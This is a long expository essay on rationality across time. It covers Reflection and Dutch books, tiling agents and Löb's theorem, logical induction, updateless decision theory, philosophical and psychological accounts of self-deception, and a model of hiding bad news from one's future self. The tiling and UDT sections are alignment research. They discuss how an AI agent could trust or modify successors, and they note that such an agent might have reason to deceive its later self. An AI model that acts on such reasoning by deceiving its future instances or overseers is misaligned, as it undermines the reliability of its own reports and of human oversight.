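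Planned self-deception violates Briggs's conditions. Suppose the historian has a credence of only 0.05 that she always finishes what she starts, but writes in her notebook that she does and expects her credence to be 0.8 by winter, so D is 0.75. She cannot be certain that her later self will have true evidence, because she is supplying false evidence. Expecting to be more confident in winter therefore gives her no reason to be more confident now, except about outcomes that the confidence would help bring about.

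Briggs also explains why the bookmaker's three bets do not prove that the historian is irrational. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain would pay $120 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $100. This person loses $20 whether or not it rains, so their beliefs are incoherent. The historian's two bets today, by contrast, could win her money. If her credence reaches 0.9 and the letter is forged, she keeps the $70 and wins $10. Her loss is certain only because her later self will pay $90 for a ticket that she now thinks is worth $70. Briggs thinks this reveals self-doubt, which is reasonable in someone who has grounds to expect a mistake. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that people who violate Reflection but conditionalize face no sure loss without some doubtful assumptions of infallibility, whereas people who update by any other rule still do.

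Even where Reflection holds, it applies only to beliefs. The historian might be certain she will read the report correctly, but expect present bias to stop her from doing the work of adding the letter. Her later self would know more than she knows now and still make what she considers the wrong choice.

### Trusting a reasoner one cannot predict

Briggs's conditions concern how a later self reasons and what evidence it has, so a person can satisfy them without knowing what that self will conclude. Vingean reflection is abstract reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one cannot predict, especially a system very similar to oneself. The Alignment Forum entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its makers could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively, because they knew how it searched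 through possible games. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how an AI system could reason reliably about future versions of itself that were far more intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a strict form of the problem in 2013. Their agent acts only when it has a formal proof that an action meets some criterion, such as being safe. It can also build a successor, which can build another, and so on. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats over time, like tiles across a floor. The agent must decide whether to approve a successor that follows the same rule and relies on the same logic.

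### Löb's theorem

An obstacle comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A", and □A for the arithmetical statement that a proof of A exists in T. Löb's theorem is then:

If T ⊢ (□A → A), then T ⊢ A

The system T can prove "if A has a proof in T, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. If A is a contradiction, the quoted statement means that T is consistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

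The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if L has a proof in T, then A". Suppose T ⊢ (□A → A).

1. A proof of L would also give a proof of "if L has a proof, then A", because the two are equivalent.
2. T could check the proof of L and so prove that L has one. Together with step 1, this would give a proof of A.
3. The reasoning so far is simple enough to carry out inside T, so T ⊢ (□L → □A).
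4. Combining this with the assumption gives T ⊢ (□L → A).
5. The statement □L → A is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
6. L now has a proof, so T ⊢ □L, and step 4 gives T ⊢ A.

The agent runs into the theorem when it tries to approve its successor.

1. From the successor's design, the agent can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b is safe.
2. Before it hands over, it needs to prove that if the successor takes b, then b is safe.
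3. To get from one to the other, it needs □(b is safe) → (b is safe). It needs this for every b, because it cannot predict which actions the successor will choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T can already prove safe. If T proved it for every action, T would prove every action safe, including disastrous ones.

This is the Löbian obstacle, which the LessWrong entry *Tiling agents* describes as the inability to form this kind of trust. The successor may be entirely reliable, but the agent cannot prove this in general. The agent would have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions is safe, so it would gain little by handing control to a better reasoner.

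An agent with a stronger system can approve a successor with a weaker one. Suppose T₁ is T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T. An agent that starts with ten such additions can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight, but after ten handovers the last successor has none left. Each successor also has a weaker system than the agent before it, which is a poor result for agents meant to improve.

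### Checking proofs and using probabilities

An agent can avoid the obstacle by examining each proof when it arrives. Once it has seen a proof in T that b is safe, it can prove the same thing itself without trusting T in general. Amin argued in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) that the changes programs make to themselves should be required to carry proofs, so that people can establish properties of a program even though it can rewrite itself. Checking proofs works only if a reliable checker is still there when the change comes, and a person who leaves a decision to her later self will not be there to check it.

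Another approach is to settle for high probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. However, the usual arguments for the laws of probability assume that a person already knows all the logical consequences of her beliefs, and such a person would have nothing to learn from a later self who had only done more calculation.

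Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, drops that assumption. A logical inductor gives probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet settled, and revises them as it calculates further. The standard it has to meet is that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors have a property called self-trust, which resembles Reflection. If Pₙ is the inductor's credence on day n and Pₘ its credence on a later day m, then roughly

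Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) > x) ≳ x

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as n grows". If the inductor learned that it would later be more than 90 per cent confident that some distant digit of π is even, it should already be at least about 90 per cent confident. It does not need to know how the later calculation will go. It also avoids Löb's obstacle, because it trusts its later credences only approximately and never has to prove that they are right.

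The property holds in the long run, so it guarantees little about any particular day. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and that it can make some mistakes as long as they do not form a pattern that others could efficiently exploit. The theorem also assumes that the same process runs throughout, so the historian cannot use it to justify trusting a future self who has lost half her notes. Nor does it show whether that self will still want to finish the book.

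### Selves that would leave each other alone

Demski and colleagues are interested mainly in choices. They say that one temporal self trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. This trust depends on which modifications are available. The historian may not want to change how her winter self reads laboratory reports but be keen to change what time that self gets up.

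The starting point is a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $100, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10, so an agent that decides on its current information refuses. Its earlier self would therefore have wanted to commit it to paying. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. It therefore pays the $10, as its earlier self would have wanted.

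Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses a response to every possible situation in one calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, provided that results depend only on the agent's behaviour and not on how that behaviour came about. Any such plan is worth the same as another plan that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. They find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so no self has to trust another. A realistic agent also could not work out all its responses beforehand.

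The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time and has to guess the others. In one example, an agent chooses twice between pressing a red button and a green one. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. After the first press, the experimenter erases its memory of the choice and tells it that this is the second try. If p is its credence that its other self chooses red, the expected payoff in dollars is 5p for red and 10(1 − p) for green, so it presses red whenever p is above 2/3. The two selves can end up with $5 although both would prefer $10, as the historian's selves did with her filing system.

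An agent in this trap has a good reason to modify itself, so a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to rule the trap out. Demski and colleagues first do so by assuming that the agent judges the separate parts of any better plan to be at least as good as its own choices. They admit that the agent's self-trust then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". Their main theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

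- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other situation and cannot force further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth the same as behaving identically now, without the modification, and giving that response anyway.
- If the agent leaves one of two choices to a rule that picks the best combination, it expects to do at least as well as if it had fixed both.
- The response that seems best by itself also belongs to the best combination.
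- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions it will choose.

Forcing a later response cannot be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later response. By the third assumption, the agent can expect at least that much if it leaves the later response to a rule for picking the best combination. The last two assumptions imply that it will follow that rule anyway, so it gains nothing by forcing the response. Similarly, if the historian is sure to use the letter after a clean report, binding herself to use it adds nothing to the 8 she already expects. The theorem does not show that modification is worse, however, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself.

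The third assumption is very strong because it requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this with knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their proofs as sketches and have not yet combined them with a realistic account of limited reasoning. One difficulty is that UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which in a logical inductor are close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want an agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to, but they can only conjecture which conditions would achieve this.

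A follow-up manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to misjudge its later choices. If leaving a choice open falls short of the best combination by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, modifying itself can look better by at most ε. The manuscript also argues that for a suitable learning agent such errors shrink to zero on average. But the agent could still keep making mistakes for ever. If it went wrong only on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would have made 100 mistakes by day 10,000, or 1 per cent, and it might make a permanent change to itself on any of those days.

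One version of the manuscript's argument also requires that a choice in one situation carries no information about the choice in another. Suppose one option is worth 0.9 if the agent later chooses well and 0.2 if it chooses badly, while a second is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better in either case. But if the agent expects to choose badly after taking the first and well after taking the second, it will value them at 0.2 and 0.8 and take the second. As with the historian's free Mondays, whether this is a mistake depends on whether the present choice affects the later one or merely predicts it. The manuscript describes ways to drop the requirement, either by accepting less than the best possible result or by requiring the agent to explore.

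None of these results about UDT cover agents whose goals change, because they all assume that every temporal self maximises the same utility function. The historian expects present bias to change what she wants on the day, so she may have good reason to bind her winter self with a contract. It is less clear that the results exclude faulty memory. Demski and colleagues treat memories as part of what the agent observes, so a false memory is just another observation to respond to. Writing a false note changes what a later self will observe but not how it would respond to any given observation, so it does not count as self-modification in their model. An agent that meets all five assumptions might therefore still have a reason to lie to its later self.

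## Whether an agent can deceive itself on purpose

An agent with a reason to lie to its later self may still be unable to do it. The historian would like to believe by winter that she always finishes what she starts. A friend who wanted to convince her could show her only the work she finished. To convince herself the same way, she would have to hide the unfinished work from herself, although she already knows about it.

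### Two paradoxes

Philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on lying to someone else. A typical liar knows the truth and deliberately gets another person to believe something false. *Real self-deception* (Mele, 1997) describes two paradoxes that arise if the liar and the victim are the same person.

The static paradox concerns the historian's state of mind. As the deceiver, she believes that she does not always finish what she starts, and as the victim, she believes that she does. Mele treats a belief as a credence above 0.5, so the historian would need credences above 0.5 in both a statement and its negation. These add up to more than 1, which the laws of probability forbid. People sometimes have inconsistent credences without noticing, but it is hard to see how she could miss a contradiction this plain, especially if she wants the false belief because she has recognised the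 truth.

The dynamic paradox concerns the agent's plan to deceive herself. If she does this intentionally, she presumably knows what she is doing, and then the trick should fail. Lynch (2009), in *Prospects for an Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, tests this against several ordinary methods of deception. She cannot fall for a lie she knows is a lie, or for evidence she knows she has distorted. If rationalizing means giving bad arguments, she cannot do it intentionally and be convinced, because she would know the arguments were bad. If she deliberately collects evidence for only one side, she knows she has done so and has no reason to trust what she collected.

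Lynch doubts that lying to someone else is a good model of what people ordinarily mean by self-deception. The model rests on the assumption that doing something to oneself is the same as doing it to another person. By that reasoning, someone who taught herself Latin must already have known it. He still thinks it worth asking whether anyone could deceive herself in the way the model describes. He also notes that even in ordinary lying, the deceiver need not believe the truth at the moment the victim is fooled, since he could post a deceptive letter and die before it arrives.

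### Believing at will

The most direct way to deceive oneself on purpose would be to decide to believe something. Bennett, in *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, asks whether a bribe or a threat could make a person do this. He excludes cases in which the offer is itself evidence. Suppose you think a man would never threaten anyone, and he threatens to kick your shins unless you believe that he would. You will believe it, but only because he has just threatened you. Bennett also excludes cases in which the bribe makes you do something else that later leads to the belief. People can raise an arm for a reward without an intermediate step, but it seems that nobody can acquire a belief that way.

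In *Deciding to believe* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that our inability to believe at will, unlike our inability to blush at will, is more than a fact about human psychology. His first argument is that beliefs aim at truth. If the historian could acquire a belief at will, she could acquire it whether or not it was true, and Williams doubted that she could then think of it beforehand as a belief. His more cautious version is that she could not afterwards take something to be true while knowing that she had come to believe it at will. She could therefore never recognise any of her present beliefs as one she had acquired at will, so Williams thought she could not know that she had the ability.

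In his second argument, Williams pointed out that people can come to believe that it is raining because it is raining and their eyes are working. A state that someone could produce at will would have no such regular connection with her surroundings, so he concluded that it would not be a belief about the world.

Bennett rejects both arguments, although he agrees that belief is involuntary and admits that he cannot explain why. Against the first, he replies that a person can expect beforehand that her new belief will be false and that she will be deluded, and still want this. Against the more cautious version, he imagines a community called Credam whose members can acquire beliefs at will. A Credamite who does this forgets how he came by the belief. He can do it only with claims for which he already sees some evidence, and only if the change would not upset most of his other beliefs. If a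 neighbour later tells him what he did, he either disbelieves the neighbour or accepts the story and usually loses the belief. Once he has lost it, he remembers willing it. So each Credamite knows from past cases that he has the ability, even though he never recognises a present belief as one he willed.

Bennett also thinks that Williams's arguments would rule out something Williams accepted, which is that a person could arrange to acquire a belief through hypnosis or drugs. Such a belief would be just as hard to keep while knowing where it came from as one acquired at will, and it would have no better connection with the senses. Bennett allows that most beliefs about the world must come from perception, but sees no reason why all of them must.

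A bribe to believe something, like the million in Kavka's toxin puzzle, rewards only a state of mind. It gives a person a reason to want the belief but no evidence that the belief is true. The Credamites avoid this problem only because they forget, and Bennett does not claim that real people could do the same. The historian will need a less direct method if she wants to change her own mind.

### Forgetting the plan

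One way an agent can deceive itself on purpose is to plant false evidence and read it after forgetting the plan. Suppose an official who knows she is guilty falsifies her own diary and emails, and when she reads them a year later, she has forgotten both her guilt and her plan. She avoids the static paradox because she never believes that she is guilty and that she is innocent at the same time. She also avoids the dynamic paradox because she no longer knows, when she reads the false entries, that she wrote them to mislead herself.

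Mele describes Ike, a forgetful prankster who has fooled his friends by writing false entries in their diaries. Ike writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class that day, expecting to forget that this is untrue. Weeks later, he reads the entry and believes it. Mele accepts that Ike has deceived himself intentionally, since Ike meant to make himself believe something false and succeeded. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin's example of a false diary entry works the same way.

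For Ike's plan to work, he may need to forget more than the one entry. Suppose he is brilliant in one class in ten and always records it, and he writes a false entry after 5 per cent of the other classes. When he finds an entry, his credence that it is true should be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.69. If he writes false entries after 30 per cent of the other classes, his credence should be only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.27. So a habitual prankster who remembers his habit will not trust his diary, even if he has forgotten every prank. Lynch makes the related point that plans to deceive a future self are threatened by what that self will know about the past.

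Whether Ike and the official deceive themselves or only their later selves depends partly on how one counts selves. If a person is a single agent throughout her life, the official who wrote the emails is the same agent who believes them, so she has deceived herself. If her earlier and later selves are separate agents, the earlier one has lied to the later one. Either way, the later self has done nothing irrational, because she believes what her records support and ignores none of her evidence, as she would if a colleague had forged the records.

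Critics doubt that such plans explain much ordinary self-deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neil Levy objects that many cases of planned self-deception lack the tension and indirectness usual in self-deception. People also often seem to deceive themselves immediately. An academic may convince herself that her article is excellent while she is still reading the accurate criticisms in the rejection letter, before she has had time to forget anything.

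### Pascal's route

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher, recommended a slower method to people who wanted to believe in Christianity but could not. As Bennett describes it, they should keep pious company, read holy books and pray, and belief would follow.

A simple bet shows why someone might try to deceive herself. Suppose an atheist has a credence of 0.01 that God exists. She thinks that believing in him would be worth 10,000 units to her if he does exist, and that living as a believer would make her worse off by 50. Her expected gain is 0.01 × 10,000 − 50 = 50, so she has a reason to want the belief. But the calculation leaves her credence at 0.01, and she has to rely on the habits of living as a believer to raise it.

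Unlike the official, the atheist need not forget her plan. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she may remember at the end that she set out to believe because it seemed the best bet, and decide that by God's grace even this misguided path led her to the truth. She knows the plan both before and after she comes to believe that God exists. The method works because some mental processes, such as the tendency to believe what one practises, continue without anyone keeping a plan in mind. The philosopher Mark Johnston calls these "autonomous means".

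Her later self is less innocent than the official's, because she remembers a reason to doubt her belief. If the religious life produces belief in 90 per cent of the people who try it, whether or not God exists, then her believing now is no evidence for God. By her old standards, her credence should still be 0.01 unless she has learned something else. If she explains this away because she wants to keep her faith, her later self is taking part in the deception. But if God exists, her belief is true, and on most definitions she is not deceived, however badly she formed it. She may also have found real evidence in the books.

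Lynch thinks the best prospect for intentional self-deception is a related method that relies on attention. He describes Harry, a goalkeeper who has been letting in easy shots and suspects he is not very good. Whenever Harry thinks about those shots, he turns his attention to his few good saves. After doing this repeatedly, he may forget the bad performances and come to believe he is a good goalkeeper.

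One might object that Harry has to remember what he is trying not to think about. Lynch compares him to someone going to sleep. A person can intentionally lie down in a dark, quiet room without knowing, once she is asleep, that she is sleeping. Harry can likewise intentionally think about something else without knowing later that he has forgotten the missed shots. Unlike the other methods, this one may destroy some of the knowledge of what he is doing that stands in his way. It is less clear whether people can do this. Lynch cites studies by the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who found that people have great difficulty getting rid of an unwanted thought.

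### Dividing the mind

Self-deception through forgetting, new habits or repeated distraction takes time. The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Pears divided the mind into parts to explain how someone could be both deceiver and deceived at the same moment.

Davidson's version starts by distinguishing two separate beliefs, p and not-p, from a single belief in "p and not-p", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains. Nobody could knowingly believe that a book is both nearly finished and not nearly finished. But the historian might sincerely tell her editor that her book is nearly finished while planning next year's leave around the half she still has to write. On Davidson's view, she can hold both beliefs as long as something in her mind keeps them apart.

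Davidson thought that she still believes the truth, because something has to explain why she avoids her page counts, and he thought it was her recognition that they are bad news. If that recognition keeps her self-deception going, it has to last as long as the self-deception does. One part of her mind then knows how much remains, while another part doesn't. The part that knows also directs her away from the page counts, and she is not conscious of it.

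Whether this counts as self-deception depends on how separate the parts are. Pears sometimes treated the deceiving part as something like an agent. This makes it easy to see how a plan could work, since one part can keep it secret from the other, but it looks more like one agent deceiving another inside the same head. Davidson denied that there is more than one agent. His historian is more clearly deceiving herself, but it is harder to say who carries out the plan if no part of her can plan.

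The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim claimed to have found evidence that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once. They played people recordings of voices and asked which were their own. Some failed to recognise their own voice but still showed physical reactions that usually accompany recognition, such as changes in the skin's electrical response. Mele is not persuaded that these reactions show a belief. The threshold for a physical reaction to a familiar sound may be lower than the threshold for identifying it. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so Gur and Sackeim's participants may have responded to a voice as familiar without believing at any level that it was theirs.

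Some research supports the idea that people can pursue a goal flexibly without being conscious of it. If so, an unconscious plan to deceive oneself might not require any unusual division of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this research as controversial, and some philosophers doubt that it applies to self-deception.

### Mele's account

Mele thinks that most self-deception involves no plan at all. He accepts that Ike's trick is possible and that hidden intentions may be too, but sees no good evidence that they are at work in ordinary cases. A wish can affect what people notice, remember and look for without their intending it to. He gives four conditions that are together enough for a person to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

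1. The belief is false.
2. She treats evidence that bears on it, or seems to, in a way that her motives have biased.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in the normal way, not through some strange accident.
4. The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite belief more strongly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele later added two conditions for self-deception: the person is conscious of a significant chance that her belief is false, and she reaches it by reasoning she wrongly regards as properly critical. He does not claim that every self-deceived person meets all of his conditions. For example, a historian of philosophy who hopes that Plato agreed with her may search so selectively that she finds only passages in her favour. Mele would still call her self-deceived, even though the evidence she found supports her belief.

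Neither paradox arises on this account, since the self-deceiver doesn't have to believe the truth or set out to believe a falsehood. Mele's example is Don, whose journal article has just been rejected. Don hopes the decision was wrong, and as he reads the referees' comments, he decides they misunderstood a complex point. A few weeks later, he rereads everything in a calmer mood and sees that they were right. He never had to believe they were right and then persuade himself otherwise.

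A person can even direct her thoughts intentionally without intending to deceive herself. Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died, likes to look at photographs of the two of them playing, and she avoids thinking about the times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. Eventually she comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her most. She chose what to think about for comfort, not to acquire that belief. She uses the same method as Harry, but without a deceptive purpose that could defeat itself.

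Mele supports his account with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the claim did not threaten, the difference was much smaller, and heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When Kunda described the dangers as fairly modest, the difference among the women disappeared. The threat therefore seems to have affected the women's judgement. They may have looked harder for flaws in the article or read it less carefully, and they could have done either without planning to.

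### Why only some wishes bias belief

William Talbott and José Luis Bermúdez object that Mele cannot explain why people deceive themselves about some things and not others. If a strong wish is enough to bias belief, it should do so whenever the wish and the evidence are similar. Before Don submitted his article, he wanted just as much to believe it was ready, because he had other work waiting, and his evidence was as good as it was when the rejection arrived. Yet he looked for new objections and revised for another week. Talbott would say that Don unconsciously decided to deceive himself after the rejection but not before the submission.

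Mele replies that something must still explain why Don decided to deceive himself on one occasion and not on the other. Whatever explains that might directly explain why he was biased on only one occasion, without any decision to deceive himself. For instance, before submitting the article he may have badly wanted to avoid sending off unfinished work, while after the rejection he had little reason to fear misjudging the referees. Mele develops this into a general answer based on how bad different errors would be, and *Setting limits on self-deception* examines that answer.

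His reply removes one argument for hidden intentions, but it does not give a way to predict which wishes will bias belief. Someone who looks for a difference only after the event will nearly always find one. But intentionalists have the same problem unless they can say in advance when people will intend to deceive themselves.

### The cold-water experiment

The best-known experiment on the subject, reported in Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), gave people a chance to fake a sign of good health. Thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water before and after exercise. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), they thought the study was about the psychological and medical aspects of athletics. Between the two trials, the experimenters told some of them that tolerating the water for longer after exercise was a sign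 of a healthy heart, and told the others that tolerating it for less time was.

The students tended to keep an arm in cold water for a longer or shorter time, depending on which suggested a healthier heart. This could not affect their hearts, so they were changing only the evidence. Most denied doing it on purpose. The website Dinámicas Grupales reports that nine admitted it, and that only 20 per cent of these nine thought they had the healthier type of heart, compared with about 60 per cent of those who denied it.

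The difference makes sense if the denials were sincere. Suppose half of all people have a healthy heart, and 80 per cent of them naturally tolerate the water for longer after exercise, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. A person who notices a natural increase should raise her credence that her heart is healthy from 0.5 to 0.8. But she could keep her arm in longer on purpose with either kind of heart, so doing that should leave her credence at 0.5. A student could therefore reassure herself only if she did not realise she was doing it on purpose.

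The groups were small, though. If the reported percentages correspond to 2 of the 9 students who admitted trying and 17 of the 29 who denied it, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. Also, some of the students who denied trying may have been telling the truth.

Quattrone and Tversky drew a stronger conclusion. They adopted Gur and Sackeim's definition of self-deception and argued that many students believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that many of them did try and that most of the denials were sincere, but he sees no need for the second belief. In his view, a student's desire for a healthy heart and her belief that a longer time would be a sign of one are enough to explain why she kept her arm in the water. She need not have believed at any level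 that this was why she did it. He compares her to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

On Mele's reading, the students still deceived themselves. Their wish for good news led them to shift their tolerance and to believe that they had not done so on purpose. Quattrone and Tversky suggested that this was easy because most people think they have no control over their heart or their pain threshold, so a student could tell herself that the change must have been natural. Mele adds that her wish may have made this thought more prominent and drawn her attention away from signs that she was trying, such as how much her arm hurt.

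Quattrone and Tversky did not directly measure what the students unconsciously believed, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two readings is right. Mele's reading has the advantage of assuming less. Neither reading suggests that people can deceive themselves by following a conscious plan, since most of the students who knew what they were doing were not reassured.

Later experiments suggest that this kind of self-deception needs some room for doubt about what one did. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) reports four experiments in which participants tracked dots as fast as they could. Some heard that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence, and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. They adjusted their performance and treated the result as a natural sign of their intelligence only when the feedback about their speed was vague, not when it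 gave exact figures. If this applies to the historian, she will find it harder to believe that the book is nearly done when she writes down her page count every evening than when she notes only that the day went well.

### Choosing a useful bias

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that people should not try to deceive themselves, even when a false belief would make them happier. In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, he considers someone who wants to choose the biases that would make her happiest. To choose well, she would need to know what each bias would lead to, which requires an accurate view of the world. But then she would already have the view that the bias was supposed to remove.

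Yudkowsky's example is a driver who would worry less if she overestimated her skill. Suppose the peace of mind is worth 5 units of utility to her and a serious crash would lose her 10,000. The optimism is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of a crash by less than 1 in 2,000. She cannot know whether it does without knowing how well she drives, and once she knows that, she can no longer simply be optimistic. If she chooses optimism without finding out, she is risking her life, and Yudkowsky calls that choice "willful stupidity".

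The official's plan is one way around the argument. An earlier self could use her accurate view to choose a bias, and then arrange for a later self to lose that view. Yudkowsky anticipates this, but doubts that anyone could forget the accurate view and then forget having forgotten it, as the plan would require. His argument therefore depends on human memory as well as logic. Ike shows that ordinary forgetfulness could be enough for a small matter such as one day in class, but it is much less likely to work for a driver, who gets new evidence of her skill whenever she has to brake hard.

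Even if the plan works, the earlier self who made it won't be there to correct it when circumstances change. The driver may have calculated that her optimism was safe on quiet village roads. If she then moves to a city, her later self will lack the accurate view she needs to see that the optimism is no longer worth the risk. *When misleading a future self pays* considers when hiding bad news can be worthwhile despite such losses.

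### Telling oneself that it will fail

Yudkowsky's second argument is partly advice. In *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive* (2009), he responds to a reader who described his own religious outlook as close to Orwellian doublethink and said he had deliberately chosen to believe in God. Yudkowsky had earlier written that nobody can make himself believe that the sky is green by an act of will. He now admits that he wrote this both to report a fact and to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. If people keep telling themselves that they cannot get away with doublethink, the thought "But I know this isn't really true!" will come to mind whenever they try it, and they will be more likely to fail.

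Several commenters noticed that Yudkowsky's advice to believe that doublethink is impossible sounds like doublethink itself. One told him that he did not seem to believe it was impossible, only that believing so would be useful. Believers reason the same way when they defend their faith by saying it is useful to have one. Another commenter argued that the advice does nothing for people who cannot doublethink and requires those who can to lie to themselves in the hope that the lie will come true.

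Other commenters defended the advice, and Yudkowsky agreed with them. In their view, a person is not being dishonest if she tells herself something and telling herself makes it true. Yudkowsky added that she needs enough potential to begin with to legitimately expect the statement to become true once she believes it.

To make this condition exact, let c be the historian's credence that any attempt to deceive herself would fail, and suppose that the real chance of failure is 0.4 + 0.5c. If she is sure that she could fool herself, c is 0 and her attempts will fail only 40 per cent of the time. Her credence matches the real chance only when c = 0.4 + 0.5c, which gives c = 0.8. She can honestly hold that credence, and holding it doubles her protection from 0.4 to 0.8. If she tells herself that she is certain to fail, the real chance rises to 0.9, but she is then more confident than she should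 be. The commenters' objection applies to this last step, where she gains a little more protection by believing something slightly false.

The advice also covers only deliberate attempts. A commenter suggested that Yudkowsky was deceiving himself into thinking that he could not comfortably self-deceive, and he replied that he had written only about deliberate self-deception. The commenter answered that people act with many degrees of deliberation, so ruling out the most deliberate kind would leave most of their ability to deceive themselves intact. Another warned that people who take the advice will stop looking for and correcting their own self-deception. Don would have been especially at risk, because he never tried to fool himself about the referees. Telling himself that he could not do it would only have made him more confident that they were wrong.

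## When misleading a future self pays

The official who forged her diary could rely on her later self to forget the plan and trust what she read. In a 2002 model, Bénabou and Tirole asked whether hiding bad news can still be worthwhile if the later self knows about the habit and allows for it.

### What each self knows and does

The model has three dates. At the first, a person may receive bad news about her chances in a project, and she can raise or lower the probability that she will remember it. At the second, her later self decides whether to make the effort the project needs, using only what she remembers. At the third, the project succeeds or fails.

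A person can hide bad news from a future self without being able to erase a memory. Bénabou and Tirole describe a researcher who looks for reasons to think her critic has poor taste or a vested interest, and someone who starts a quarrel that will make the details of a criticism harder to recall. They add that the model would still work if people could only strengthen their memories, since rehearsing some news and neglecting the rest also makes memory selective.

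Present bias gives the earlier self a motive to mislead the later one. The later self gives up too easily by the earlier self's standards, and more confidence in success would offset some of the bias. People may also want to think well of themselves because it is pleasant or because it helps them convince others, but neither motive requires present bias.

### An illustrative example

This example uses illustrative numbers that are not from Bénabou and Tirole's paper. Suppose the historian plans to apply for a fellowship next month. The fellowship would add 10 to her utility, the effort of writing the application would subtract 3.5, and her β is 0.6. She has sent an outline to a colleague, who will write back only if he finds a serious weakness. Her chance of winning is 0.8 if he finds none and 0.5 if he finds one. His letter arrives, so her chance is 0.5.

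Today she multiplies both the effort and the fellowship by 0.6, which does not affect the comparison. Applying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and takes 3.5 in effort, so she wants her later self to apply. Next month, the effort will count in full, at 3.5, but the fellowship will be worth only 0.6 × 5 = 3, so her later self will not apply if she remembers the letter.

The two selves disagree only when the chance of winning is between 0.35 and about 0.58. Above that range both want to apply, and below it neither does. If the historian's later self would believe anything she told it, she would want it to believe the chance was 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, because that would exactly cancel the present bias.

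But her later self knows that she sometimes hides letters. When she finds none, she gives the hypothesis that none came a credence of r, the credibility of the record. Her chance of winning is then 0.8r + 0.5(1 − r), or 0.5 + 0.3r, and she applies if

0.6 × 10 × (0.5 + 0.3r) ≥ 3.5

which means that r must be at least 0.278. So the historian can motivate her later self without convincing her that no letter came. A little more than one chance in four is enough.

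Whether she can reach that figure depends on q, the chance that the colleague finds no weakness. If q is 0.5 and she hides every letter, r is 0.5 and her later self always applies. By the earlier self's standards, applying is worth 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 when the outline is sound and 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 when it has a weakness, so the average is 3. If she kept every letter, her later self would apply only when the outline is sound, and the average would be 2.25. Hiding the letters is therefore better by the earlier self's standards, even though her later self knows that she hides them.

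The later self would do better if she could count on seeing every letter. To her, applying without a letter is worth 0.6 × 6.5 − 3.5 = 0.4 on average. If she always saw the letter, she would apply only when the fellowship was worth 4.8 to her, and would average 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. Bénabou and Tirole find that the later self always prefers more information about her own prospects. They judge whether self-deception is worthwhile by the earlier self's valuation, so someone who thinks the later self's view should count equally could reach a different answer.

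### When good news stops working

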